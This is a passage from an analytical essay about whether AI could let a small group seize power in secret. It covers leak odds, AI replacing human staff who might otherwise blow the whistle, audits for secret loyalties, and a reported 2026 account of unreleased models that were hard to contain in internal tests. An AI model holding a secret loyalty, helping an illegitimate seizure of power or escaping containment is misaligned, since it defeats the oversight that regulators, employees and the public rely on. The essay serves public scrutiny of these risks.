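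AI could also shorten the work. Hagen notes that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy. A seizure of power, for example, might be irreversible by the time anyone wrote about it. If 50 people had to stay silent for six months rather than five years, the risk of a leak at Dragonfly's rate would be about 6 per cent.

If the system that The Decoder describes works, one security officer could do a leak search that once took a team, so there would be fewer potential witnesses like Gouthro. The searches would presumably leave records, but someone would have to know to ask for them.

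AI systems would not necessarily be more obedient than the people they replaced, because developers can train them to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules to this effect, along with audits for secret loyalties. But the leader may control the training. An outside auditor who can inspect it would restore some of the independent scrutiny that a large staff used to provide.

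### Leaks from AI companies in 2026

Even so, AI companies leak a great deal. In November 2026, less than eight weeks after the news about OpenAI's three researchers, more than two dozen people told Axios about internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models were difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed they could be released safely. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026).

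The companies did not dispute this in the replies Axios published. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

The sources evidently thought speaking was worth the risk, which is good evidence that fear of dismissal hasn't silenced people at these companies. It is weaker evidence about covert projects, because many colleagues shared the sources' worries and some of their leaders had already voiced similar ones in public. Mills quotes a September post in which Anthropic's head of alignment wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". An employee who repeats a common complaint is hard to identify and can expect sympathy. If only five people know about a secret loyalty, one who reports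 it can't expect to stay anonymous or to be believed at first.

Large companies will probably keep leaking what thousands of their employees know, but a project known to only a few people could stay hidden for as long as its leader needed. Some of Axios's sources said the companies were debating whether to keep their most advanced models internal. Doing so might be safer in other respects, but regulators and the public would depend more on employees to find out what the models could do.
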